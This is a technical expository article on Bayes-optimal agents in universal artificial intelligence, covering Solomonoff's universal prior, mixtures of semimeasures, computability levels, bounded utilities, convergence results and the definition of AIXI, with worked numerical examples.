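# Bayes-optimal agents in universal artificial intelligence

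## Agents, environments, priors and what Bayes-optimal means

Universal artificial intelligence is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies idealised agents that know almost nothing about their environments. Such an agent assumes only that its environment belongs to some very large class, such as all environments a computer could simulate. It assigns a probability to each environment in that class, updates these probabilities as it observes what happens, and chooses actions that maximise its expected reward. An agent that does this perfectly, with no limit on its computing time, is Bayes-optimal. The field grew out of Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction. Its best-known agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, and researchers use it to describe ideal learning and planning with unlimited computation.

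A Bayes-optimal agent acts as well as possible according to the beliefs it started with. Those beliefs may be poor, so the agent can be Bayes-optimal and still perform badly.

### Agent and environment

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and the data packets it sends, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

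Two rules generate the history. A policy, usually written π, gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment, written ν, gives the probability of each percept after each history and action. Multiplying them step by step yields the probability of any history:

π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

Game theorists call a policy a strategy, an agent a player and a reward a payoff. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) give both sets of terms in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* because their results draw on both fields.

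Most work on reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, an environment whose next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Universal artificial intelligence drops that assumption. The next percept may depend on the entire history, the agent may observe only part of the environment's state, and there may be traps from which the agent can never recover. The theory still makes the simplifying assumption that the agent stands outside its environment and that the two affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model. It fits a chess program well but a robot less well, because the robot's computer is part of the world it acts on.

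### Discounting and value

An infinite sum of rewards can diverge, so the agent weights the reward at each step t by γₜ, where the weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy in an environment, after a given history, is the expected weighted sum of the remaining rewards, divided by the sum of the remaining weights. The division keeps values between 0 and 1. The reward at step 100 has the same weight γ₁₀₀ whether the agent plans at step 1 or at step 99, so the passage of time alone never gives it a reason to change its plan.

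The usual choice is geometric discounting, where each weight is a fixed fraction γ of the one before. With r₀ for the next reward, the value after history h is then

V(h) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

How far ahead such an agent looks depends on γ. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that covers all but a chosen fraction of the remaining weight. At γ = 0.99, the horizon that covers 99 per cent of the weight is 459 steps. The horizon stays constant under geometric discounting. If the weights fall as a power of t instead, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to the agent's age.

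The action value Q(h, a) is the value of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, give the Bellman equations, which express each kind of value through the other:

V(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) · Q(h, a)

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ν(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γV(hae)]

Here r is the reward in percept e, and hae is the history h extended by action a and percept e. The top line averages over the agent's possible actions, and the bottom line averages over the environment's possible percepts. For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average in the top line. Expanding the equations then gives a tree that alternates between the agent's best action and a random percept from the environment. An agent that knew its environment would only have to search this tree, which is a planning problem.

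### Prior, mixture and posterior

The agent doesn't know its environment. It has a countable class of candidate environments and a prior, which assigns each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), with the weights summing to at most 1. The standard theory assumes that the true environment is in the class. Leike considers this a weak assumption when the class contains all computable environments, because nothing in known physics appears to be incomputable.

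The prior turns the whole class into one environment, the mixture ξ:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The double bar means "if the agent takes these actions". No single term can exceed the sum, so ξ assigns every sequence of percepts at least w(ν) times the probability that ν assigns it. This property is called dominance, and the convergence proofs in this field start from it.

After each action a and percept e the agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule:

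w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

A candidate environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. A deterministic candidate that predicted a different percept drops to zero immediately. The policy doesn't appear in the formula because the agent's action probabilities are the same whichever environment is the true one, so they cancel. The agent therefore learns nothing about the environment merely from having chosen an action.

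A Bayes-optimal policy is one with the highest possible value in ξ after every history. Kim and Lee define it as the optimum in the mixture, and so does *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents. The definition needs no separate instruction to learn, because the conditional probabilities of ξ already use the updated weights. Leike notes that an agent that plans everything at the start from the prior can make the same choices as one that replans at every step from the posterior.

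### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, A and B, at each step. Action A gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments. Action B gives a reward of 1 in environment 1 and 0 in environment 2. The prior gives environment 1 a weight of 0.3 and environment 2 a weight of 0.7.

Always choosing A has value 0.6. The expected immediate reward of B is only 0.3, so an agent that cared about nothing but the next step would never touch it. But one trial of B settles which environment is the true one. If it pays 1, the posterior weight of environment 1 jumps from 0.3 to 1 and the agent stays with B, for a value of 1. If it pays 0, the agent has lost one step and returns to A, for a value of 0.6γ. The action value of B at the start is therefore

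0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6γ = 0.3 + 0.42γ

This exceeds 0.6 when γ is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. A patient agent tries B and an impatient one doesn't, and both are Bayes-optimal for their own discount factor. A Bayes-optimal agent explores when the expected value of the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it. Leike points out that it is therefore wrong to treat the Bayes-optimal policy as pure exploitation, meaning that it only uses what it already knows, as researchers sometimes do and as he admits to having done himself.

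An agent told in advance which environment it is in would expect a value of 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72. At γ = 0.9 the Bayes-optimal agent expects 0.678. It loses the other 0.042, on average, because it has to find out which environment it is in. Leike proves that, in general, the best value in the mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the best values in its members.

The update is less abrupt if the rewards are slightly noisy. If B also gave a reward of 1 a tenth of the time in environment 2, seeing that reward once would raise the weight of environment 1 from 0.3 to 0.3/0.37, about 0.81, and the agent would have to decide how long to keep testing.

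The optimal policy depends on the prior as well as on γ. If γ stays at 0.9 in the original example but the weight of environment 1 is lowered to 0.1, trying B has a value of 0.586, less than the 0.6 from always choosing A. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore chooses A forever. Because A gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments, choosing it provides no information about which one is true, and the weights never change. If environment 1 is the true one, the agent is still Bayes-optimal, even though it receives 0.6 at every step where it could have received 1.

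The optimal policy is not always unique. With the original weights and γ exactly 5/7, trying B now, trying it in a thousand steps, never trying it and tossing a coin to decide all have value 0.6. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call this an argmax tie. Any way of breaking the tie gives an optimal policy, so it is more accurate to say *a* Bayes-optimal policy than *the* Bayes-optimal policy.

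### Measures and semimeasures

Every environment in the example returns a percept at every step. But a program that generates percepts may halt, or run forever without printing anything more, and the theory has to account for both cases.

A probability measure over sequences gives the empty sequence probability 1 and divides the probability of each sequence exactly among its one-symbol continuations. With fair coin flips, for example, each sequence of one flip has probability 1/2 and each sequence of two has probability 1/4. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of the continuations may sum to less than the probability of the sequence they continue. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example in which every binary string of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, except that the empty string has probability 1. The strings 0 and 1 then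 have probability 1/4 each, so half the probability is lost at the first symbol, and none is lost after it. A machine that prints nothing with probability 1/2 and otherwise prints fair coin flips forever produces this semimeasure.

No algorithm can remove such machines from the class, because none can tell in general which programs will keep producing output.

The missing probability can be interpreted in more than one way. The standard value function counts rewards only until the percepts stop, which treats the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a perilous environment. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 1, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. With γ = 1/2, always playing safe has value 1/2 and always taking the risk has value 1/3. Wyeth and Hutter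 know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death, and they propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. If the agent then assumes the worst, and the worst possible reward is 0, its value function is again the standard one.

### Four levels of computability

Many quantities in this theory cannot be computed exactly, and some are further from computable than others. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which includes the levels above it in the table.

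| Level | What a program can deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The exact answer, after which it halts | The number of primes below n |
| Estimable | An answer within any margin of error fixed in advance | The square root of 2 |
| Lower semicomputable | Lower bounds that rise towards the answer, with no sign of the remaining gap | The probability that a program made of random bits halts |
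| Limit computable | Guesses that converge to the answer, at an unknown rate | The nth binary digit of that halting probability |

The halting probability shows how the lower levels work. To approximate it, we run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever one of length n halts. (No program may be the beginning of another.) The total never falls, and it converges to the halting probability. But a program that has run for a billion steps may still halt on the next one, so we can't tell how much is left to add. Each binary digit of the total eventually settles, but it can flip from 0 to 1 and back before then, so its current value, unlike that of the total, isn't a bound on its final value.

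Authors use different names for these classes. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, writes "enumerable" for lower semicomputable and "approximable" for limit computable. Many authors, including Leike, write "computable" where the table has "estimable". Leike and Hutter describe a limit computable function as one with an anytime algorithm. The user can stop the algorithm at any moment and take its current answer, which will be close to the truth if it has run long enough, but the user can't know whether it has. Ordinary programs can't approximate anything above this level, and Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent above it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

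As Hutter observes, every lower semicomputable measure is estimable. A program can compute rising lower bounds on the measure's probabilities for all strings of length n, and these probabilities sum to 1. Once the bounds sum to 0.99, each is within 0.01 of the true probability, because together they can rise by at most another 0.01. This argument fails for semimeasures whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, because the total is unknown. If a class of lower semicomputable environments includes some that are not estimable, those are therefore all semimeasures that are not measures.

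### Why rewards are bounded

Leike's thesis and his paper with Hutter both assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Under these conditions, every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, by a theorem that Tor Lattimore and Hutter published in 2014. The finiteness of the action and percept sets matters because it leaves only finitely many deterministic policies that differ within the first t steps.

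Without discounting, an optimal policy may not exist. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which the agent first takes action 1. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but waiting forever yields none, so no policy is optimal.

The range from 0 to 1 is partly a convention. In an environment that is a measure, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In a semimeasure, adding a constant can change the optimal policies, because it alters how much reward the agent loses if the percepts stop. If rewards are negative, the agent can prefer an early end.

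The assumption that rewards are bounded matters much more. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considered an agent that gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, with a computable lower bound on those probabilities. He proved that a computable utility function then has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that interact with an environment over time. If the utility of a percept sequence is computable and has no upper bound, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If the utility also has no lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

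The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast prior probabilities shrink. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If some computable function stayed above B from some point on, one could write a program that looks up its own position m in the list and prints a number larger than B(m), which is a contradiction. For each j, take the program that prints B(j) and use it to build an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, then ignores the agent's actions and delivers percepts worth at least B(j). The prior probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, and B(j) exceeds the reciprocal of this bound infinitely often. So infinitely many environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility, and the sum can't converge. More experience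 doesn't change this, because these environments fit all the data by construction, so updating never lowers their weight.

Discounting alone would not fix this, because an environment can offset any fixed discount weight by giving a larger reward. A finite set of percepts does prevent the problem. It allows only finitely many reward values, so the discounted total is bounded if the weights are summable.

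De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem. The agent could have a smaller class of environments or an uncomputable utility function, or its utility could depend on something other than percepts. He thought the reliance on percepts was perhaps his most questionable assumption, and likened it to supposing that people care about their perception of their family and not about the family itself. He concluded that bounding the utility may be the simplest approach.

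## Solomonoff's universal prior and why it works, 1964 to 2011

A Bayes-optimal agent's behavior depends on its prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a very broad prior, which the literature calls M. He designed it for prediction, a simpler task than acting. A predictor observes a sequence of symbols, such as 0s and 1s, and gives a probability for each symbol before it appears. Its predictions don't affect the sequence. If any computable probability measure generates the sequence, M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, and their total expected error is finite.

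### Random programs

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can simulate every other computer if it has the right program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the string x. The usual model is a monotone Turing machine, which reads its input once from left to right and can't erase what it has printed. It need not halt, so a finite program can print an infinite sequence. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which gives

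M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

The program p includes only the bits the machine has read by the time it prints the last symbol of x, so that the same program isn't counted twice.

Suppose a 50-bit program prints 0 forever. It contributes 2⁻⁵⁰ to the probability M assigns to every string of 0s, however long. A fair coin produces a million 0s with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. But most strings of a million random bits have no program much shorter than themselves, and M gives each of them roughly the same probability as the coin does.

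Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, interprets Solomonoff's universal prior as combining two old principles. Every program consistent with the data contributes to the sum that defines the prior, which follows Epicurus's advice to keep all explanations that fit. Shorter programs contribute more, which is a form of Occam's razor.

### A mixture of semimeasures

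M can also be written as a Bayesian mixture. The class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and each member ν has the weight 2^(−K(ν)). Here K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, the length of the shortest program that approximates it from below. A fair coin has a low complexity. A coin whose bias has a thousand arbitrary binary digits has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. The mixture is

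ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

The weights sum to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another.

Leonid Levin made this construction rigorous around 1970, and mathematicians knew from then on that M and ξ agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved a stronger result in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, showing that varying the universal machine in the random-program definition gives exactly the same set of priors as varying the weights in the mixture definition.

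One half of the proof cuts each program in two. A program for a universal machine starts with a header that names some machine i, and the rest is input for machine i. The random bits spell out header i with probability 2^(−length of header i). From then on, machine i runs on random input, and the probability that its output begins with x is a lower semicomputable semimeasure νᵢ(x). So

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of header i) · νᵢ(x)

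Every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine in this way, so the right-hand side is a mixture over the whole class. To prove the converse, Wood and colleagues start from any mixture with lower semicomputable weights, break each weight into powers of 1/2, and build a universal machine with one header for each piece. The equivalence fails only for the empty string, which has probability 1 under M and less than 1 under every such mixture.

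A semimeasure can dominate the whole class without being one of these mixtures. Every mixture loses some probability at each length n, because a short program can run any other program until it has printed n symbols and then stop. Wood and colleagues take a dominating semimeasure and replace its probabilities for the first symbol with those of a fair coin. The result still dominates, but it loses no probability at the first symbol, so it can't be a mixture.

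### Dominance and the total error

Like any mixture, ξ dominates every source μ in its class, meaning that ξ(x) is at least w · μ(x), where w = 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. The same holds for M, with the header lengths in place of K. M is special because its class is large enough to include every computable source.

The error bound follows after taking logarithms:

ln [μ(x₁…xₙ) / M(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ ln (1/w)

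A string's probability is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, so the left-hand side is a sum with one term per step:

Σₜ ln [μ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)] ≤ ln (1/w)

Each term compares two log losses. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that appeared has a log loss of −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is 1/2. The sum is therefore the total loss of M minus that of a predictor that uses μ from the start. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the difference is at most 100 ln 2, or about 69 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The bound doesn't depend on n, so it holds even for infinitely many symbols.

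M may predict better than μ at some steps of a single sequence by luck. But if μ generates the data, the expected value of each term is a relative entropy, which is never negative. The expected errors therefore cannot cancel, and their infinite sum can be finite only if they go to zero.

Solomonoff's own theorem, published in 1978, states that the expected sum of squared differences between the two forecasts is at most half of ln (1/w), or about 34.7 in the example. The expected number of steps at which M's probability of a 0 is off by 0.1 or more is then at most 34.7/0.01, or about 3,470. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that the actual total error is rarely much larger than the bound on its expected value. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which adds up squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities.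 The chance that this total exceeds ln (1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For c = 20, that is less than 1 in 20,000.

Suppose the source is deterministic and the predictor always guesses the symbol with the higher probability under M. Whenever it guesses wrong, M assigned the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 or less and, by dominance, never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes in total.

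If the source is random, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities will keep making errors. Leike bounds how many more M makes. For a source with a 100-bit description, if the informed predictor's expected number of errors is a million, M's is at most about 23,700 higher. The excess grows only with the square root of the unavoidable errors, so the ratio of the two totals tends to 1. The excess is largest when the true probabilities are very close to 1/2. If the more likely symbol always has probability at least 0.6, the expected excess for a 100-bit source stays below 700, however long the sequence.

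The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter and Muchnik note that if a source always prints 0, then after n − 1 zeros M gives a 1 at step n a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Most numbers near 2¹⁰⁰⁰ take about a thousand bits to describe, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ itself takes very few. M therefore gives a 1 a much higher probability at step 2¹⁰⁰⁰ than at most nearby steps.

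The log-loss bound holds on every sequence, whatever produced it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, uses this to separate two claims. The first is that M learns the truth if the truth is computable, but he finds it hard to evaluate the assumption that nature is computable. The second is that a universal mixture never does worse than any computable predictor by more than a constant, which requires no assumption about nature. This second claim resembles Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, that induction succeeds if any method does.

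### Merging of opinions

A planning agent has to predict events far in the future as well as the next symbol. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 covers such events. Suppose that every event with positive probability under the true distribution μ also has positive probability under the forecaster's distribution. Then, with μ-probability 1, the largest difference between the two distributions' conditional probabilities for any event goes to zero as more symbols are observed. This includes events that depend on the entire infinite future. This convergence is called strong merging.

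Dominance supplies the condition, because an event to which μ gives probability p has probability at least wp under M. To see why merging follows, consider the ratio

Yₜ = M(x₁…xₜ) / μ(x₁…xₜ)

If μ generates the data, the expected next value of the ratio M/μ is never more than its current value. A non-negative quantity with this property converges with probability 1, and dominance (M ≥ wμ) keeps the limit at w or above. Once the ratio has nearly settled, M and μ must give almost the same conditional probability to whatever comes next, since any lasting difference would change the ratio again.

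Leike illustrates the theorem with the hypothesis that all ravens are black. It concerns infinitely many ravens, and no finite number of observations can establish it. But if it has probability 1 under a computable μ, its probability under M tends to 1 as observations of black ravens accumulate.

Strong merging can fail for sources outside the class. Suppose a coin has an incomputable bias r. The event that the frequency of 1s converges to exactly r has probability 1 under the true source and probability 0 under M, even after conditioning on any amount of data. M still predicts individual tosses well because it includes every coin with a rational bias, and some of those biases are arbitrarily close to r. Leike shows that the fraction of steps at which M's forecasts of the next symbols are noticeably wrong goes to zero.

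### Why the class contains semimeasures

The proofs so far would work for any countable class with positive weights. We choose lower semicomputable semimeasures because their mixture also belongs to the class. We can list all the machines without checking whether each one will keep printing. We can approximate each νᵢ from below, and also its weight 2^(−K(ν)), because a search for shorter programs can only lower the estimate of K and so raise the weight. Products and sums of rising lower bounds are also rising lower bounds, so ξ is lower semicomputable. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) approximate M itself the way one approximates the halting probability, adding 2^(−length of p) whenever a program p finishes printing x.

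A forecast is the ratio M(x0)/M(x). As the approximations of M(x0) and M(x) rise, their ratio can go up or down, so the forecasts are only limit computable.

No computable predictor can have the same guarantees, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, one can build a binary sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's forecast and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on it, and its log loss is at least ln 2 nats at every step.

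If M were computable, this recipe would produce a computable sequence whose first t bits have probability at most 2⁻ᵗ under M. Dominance requires that probability to stay at least some fixed w > 0. If w were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, there would be a contradiction by step 101. Hutter extends the argument to estimable predictors, for which a program may be unable to tell whether a forecast is exactly 1/2. The argument still works if the program chooses a bit whose probability is at most slightly more than 1/2.

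M also has an adversarial sequence of this kind, on which the predictor does no better than a coin flip, but that sequence isn't computable. A program can compute rising lower bounds on M(x0) and M(x1), but it can't determine from them when the smaller of the two has stopped growing, so it can't construct the sequence.

Sterkenburg compares this to the fact that no program can list all computable functions that return an answer for every input. If one could, we could define a new function whose answer for input i is one more than the ith function's answer, and this function would be missing from the list. If we also allow functions that sometimes run forever, a program can list them all. The new function can then be on the list at some position i, as long as it gives no answer for input i. Semimeasures avoid the contradiction in a similar way, because their probabilities need not sum to 1.

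Among the classes Hutter compared, only the lower semicomputable semimeasures contain a member that dominates all the others. The estimable measures and semimeasures don't, nor do the limit computable measures and semimeasures. He adds that the mixture's membership in the class has no value in itself for prediction, and that the main concern is whether programs can approximate the mixture at all.

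### Mixing only computable measures

Mixing only computable probability measures, without the semimeasures, may seem more natural, since the theorems above guarantee success only on computable measures. Sterkenburg points out that this mixture is already among the models in Solomonoff's 1964 paper, where Solomonoff remarked that it isn't computable. The mixture has the same kind of error bound and merges with the same sources.

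Selecting the mixture's members is difficult because no program can filter out all the machines that stop printing. Hutter and Muchnik define a mixture, D, that excludes these machines, and note that it isn't even limit computable. According to *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), Levin introduced semimeasures to make the mixture lower semicomputable. The larger class makes the prior easier to approximate, but the prior's probabilities add up to less than one.

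Solomonoff's normalisation removes M's missing probability by scaling up the forecasts for 0 and 1 at each step so that they sum to 1. This never lowers a string's probability, so the normalised prior keeps M's dominance. The normalised prior is no longer lower semicomputable, but it can still be approximated because it is limit computable.

A computable predictor can succeed only on a smaller class of measures. Leike discusses the speed prior, which penalises programs for their running time as well as their length. It is computable, and its forecasts succeed in all but a vanishing fraction of steps for every measure that a program can estimate in polynomial time. Putnam's argument still yields a computable sequence that the speed prior fails to predict, but no polynomial-time program can generate that sequence.

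### The choice of universal machine

M depends on the universal machine used to define it, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program. If that program is c bits long, the complexity of any object on the new machine exceeds its complexity on the old one by at most c bits, so the error bound rises by at most c ln 2. A 1,000-bit translation program can add as much as 693 nats to the bound, which is ten times the bound for the 100-bit source.

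The constant makes no difference in the limit, and Leike remarks that prediction eventually succeeds even with terrible machines. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, so no guarantee for a finite amount of data holds for every machine. For agents that act, a bad choice of machine can do permanent harm.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) combines this problem with incomputability. Nobody has a principled criterion for choosing the machine, so M looks subjective. M can be defended on the grounds that the choice stops mattering in the long run, but no computable approximation shares M's long-run behaviour. The paper concludes that Solomonoff prediction either depends on an arbitrary language or is useless as a guide to scientific inference and the design of agents. Putnam's argument shows why the premise about computable approximations is right. "Useless" seems too strong, though,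 since the speed prior is a computable relative of M that keeps a weaker guarantee for a smaller class.

### Failures on individual random sequences

The convergence theorems hold with probability 1, so M may still fail to converge on some exceptional sequences. One might hope that all such sequences are atypical of their source. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "typical" precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every randomness test that a program could carry out. Equivalently, M(x₁…xₙ) never exceeds some fixed multiple of μ(x₁…xₙ). Since M itself can define randomness, it would be natural for M to converge on all random sequences, and a standard textbook contained a proof that it does.

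Hutter and Muchnik found that proof to be wrong and built a counterexample, a sequence α. At step n, they append a 0 if the resulting string has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under M, and a 1 otherwise. For every n, M(α₁…αₙ) is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ, the fair coin's probability for the same string. So α is random for the fair coin, and the correct forecast is always 1/2.

Next they define a semimeasure ν that spreads probability evenly over all sequences that come before α in dictionary order. Whenever α has a 0, the sequences that branch off with a 1 come after α, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty. A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. But at a non-vanishing fraction of steps it gives the next symbol a probability of at least 2/3, so its predictions do not converge to 1/2.

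This left open whether a better choice of universal prior would avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no universal mixture avoids it. The easier of their two proofs uses a semimeasure that copies M but gives probability 0 to any string with a 1 where the rule for α calls for a 0. This semimeasure is lower semicomputable, so it has a positive weight in M. It agrees with M along α, so it never loses that weight. At each 0 in α it gives probability 0 to a 1, so M's forecasts for 0 and 1 there sum to less than 1 by a fixed margin and can't both converge to 1/2. This failure comes from the missing probability, which made M possible to approximate. The harder proof shows that the forecast for the symbol that actually appears also fails to converge.

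Hutter and Muchnik's theorem and the easier of Lattimore and Hutter's theorems concern the fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends both to any computable measure whose conditional probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

For an agent that cares about expected reward, these failures matter little. The exceptional sequences have total probability zero, and the error bounds already account for them. They are also quite special, since a program with access to a halting oracle, which determines whether any given program halts, can compute α. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that M converges on every sequence that stays random even when the randomness tests can use such an oracle.

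Other predictors avoid the failures. Hutter and Muchnik prove that D, the mixture of computable measures, converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence of every computable measure. They also construct W, a lower semicomputable semimeasure that does the same, by mixing only semimeasures that are almost measures. But W doesn't dominate the full class, and nobody knows how fast it converges. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether a semimeasure that dominates the class without being a mixture could converge on every sequence random for the fair coin.

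## AIXI and what its Bayes-optimality guarantees, 2000 to 2007

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't influence what it observes, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so an agent needs probabilities for percepts given its actions. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) extended Solomonoff's prior in this way and combined it with sequential decision theory, the standard theory of maximising expected reward when the probabilities are known, to define AIXI. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal policy for a universal prior over all lower semicomputable environments. It learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, but whether a Bayes-optimal agent also learns to behave well depends on the class of environments in its prior.

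### Programs that respond to actions

To extend the prior, we give the universal machine a second input tape, which carries the agent's actions. A program reads the action a₁, writes the percept e₁, reads a₂, writes e₂, and so on. The prior is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over programs p whose output begins with e₁…eₜ when they read a₁…aₜ

AIXI's prior over programs is equivalent to a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments ν with weights 2^(−K(ν)), so it covers random environments as well as deterministic ones. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that, in the program version, AIXI learns by eliminating programs whose output disagrees with the history.

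The machine has to write e₁ before it reads a₂, so no percept can depend on a later action. Hutter calls environments with this property chronological. Without this condition, the class would include rules such as "the first percept is a copy of the second action". That rule assigns a probability to every percept sequence given any action sequence, but no agent could interact with it, because the first percept has to arrive before the agent chooses its second action.

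The prior assigns no probabilities to the agent's actions. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) mentions an alternative that he could not rule out, in which the actions are also random variables with a universal distribution and the agent conditions on them. Such an agent could change its beliefs about the environment merely because it had acted, which AIXI never does.

Solomonoff's error bound carries over to agents that take actions. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that, for any sequence of actions, the expected sum of squared prediction errors is at most K(μ) ln 2, where μ is the true environment.

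### The formula

Hutter's original agent has a fixed lifetime of m steps and doesn't discount. At step t it takes the action

aₜ = argmax over aₜ of Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

Each sum runs over the possible percepts at one step, and each maximum runs over the possible actions at the next. "Argmax" means the action that gives the highest result.

Suppose that two steps remain after history h. We work backwards. If the agent has taken action a and received percept e with reward r, only one choice is left, and its best expected reward is

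V(hae) = max over a′ of Σ ξ(e′ | hae, a′) · r′, summed over e′

By the Bellman equation, the value of taking a is the average of r + V(hae) over the possible percepts e. Substituting the expression for V(hae) and choosing the best a gives

max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) · max over a′ of Σ ξ(e′ | hae, a′) · (r + r′)

Multiplying the two conditional probabilities gives the joint probability of e and e′, which yields the general formula with m = t + 1. The maximum over a′ is inside the sum over e because the agent sees e before it chooses a′.

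The earlier example with actions A and B shows why this order matters. A always gives a reward of 0.6, while B gives 1 in environment 1, which has weight 0.3, and 0 in environment 2. With two steps left and no discounting, taking A twice is worth 1.2. Trying B first is worth 0.3 · 2 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 1.02, so the agent takes A. With four steps left, trying B first is worth 0.3 · 4 + 0.7 · 1.8 = 2.46, against 2.4 for taking A every time, so the agent tries B. If it had to fix all four actions in advance, it could not use what it learned from trying B, and its best plan would be A four times.

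The lifetime m is a free parameter, and Hutter found no obvious way to remove it. He describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work and is rewarded only for holidays. With a lifetime of 930 days, the best plan is to work for 30 days and rest for 900. With a longer lifetime, the agent works longer before resting, and in the limit it works forever and receives no reward. Later definitions of AIXI, including Leike's, avoid this problem by using discount weights with a finite sum.

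### Learning the value of its own policy

Write V(π, ν) for the value of policy π in environment ν, and V*(ν) for the highest value that any policy has there. Most of the results below rely on the fact that value is linear in the mixture:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

This holds because a value is a sum of rewards multiplied by the probabilities of histories, and the probability of a history in ξ is the weighted sum of its probabilities in the members. In the example with γ = 0.9, the policy of trying B once and then choosing the better action has value 1 in environment 1 and 0.54 in environment 2. The weighted average of these two values is 0.678, the value computed earlier. After any given history, the same equation holds with the posterior weights.

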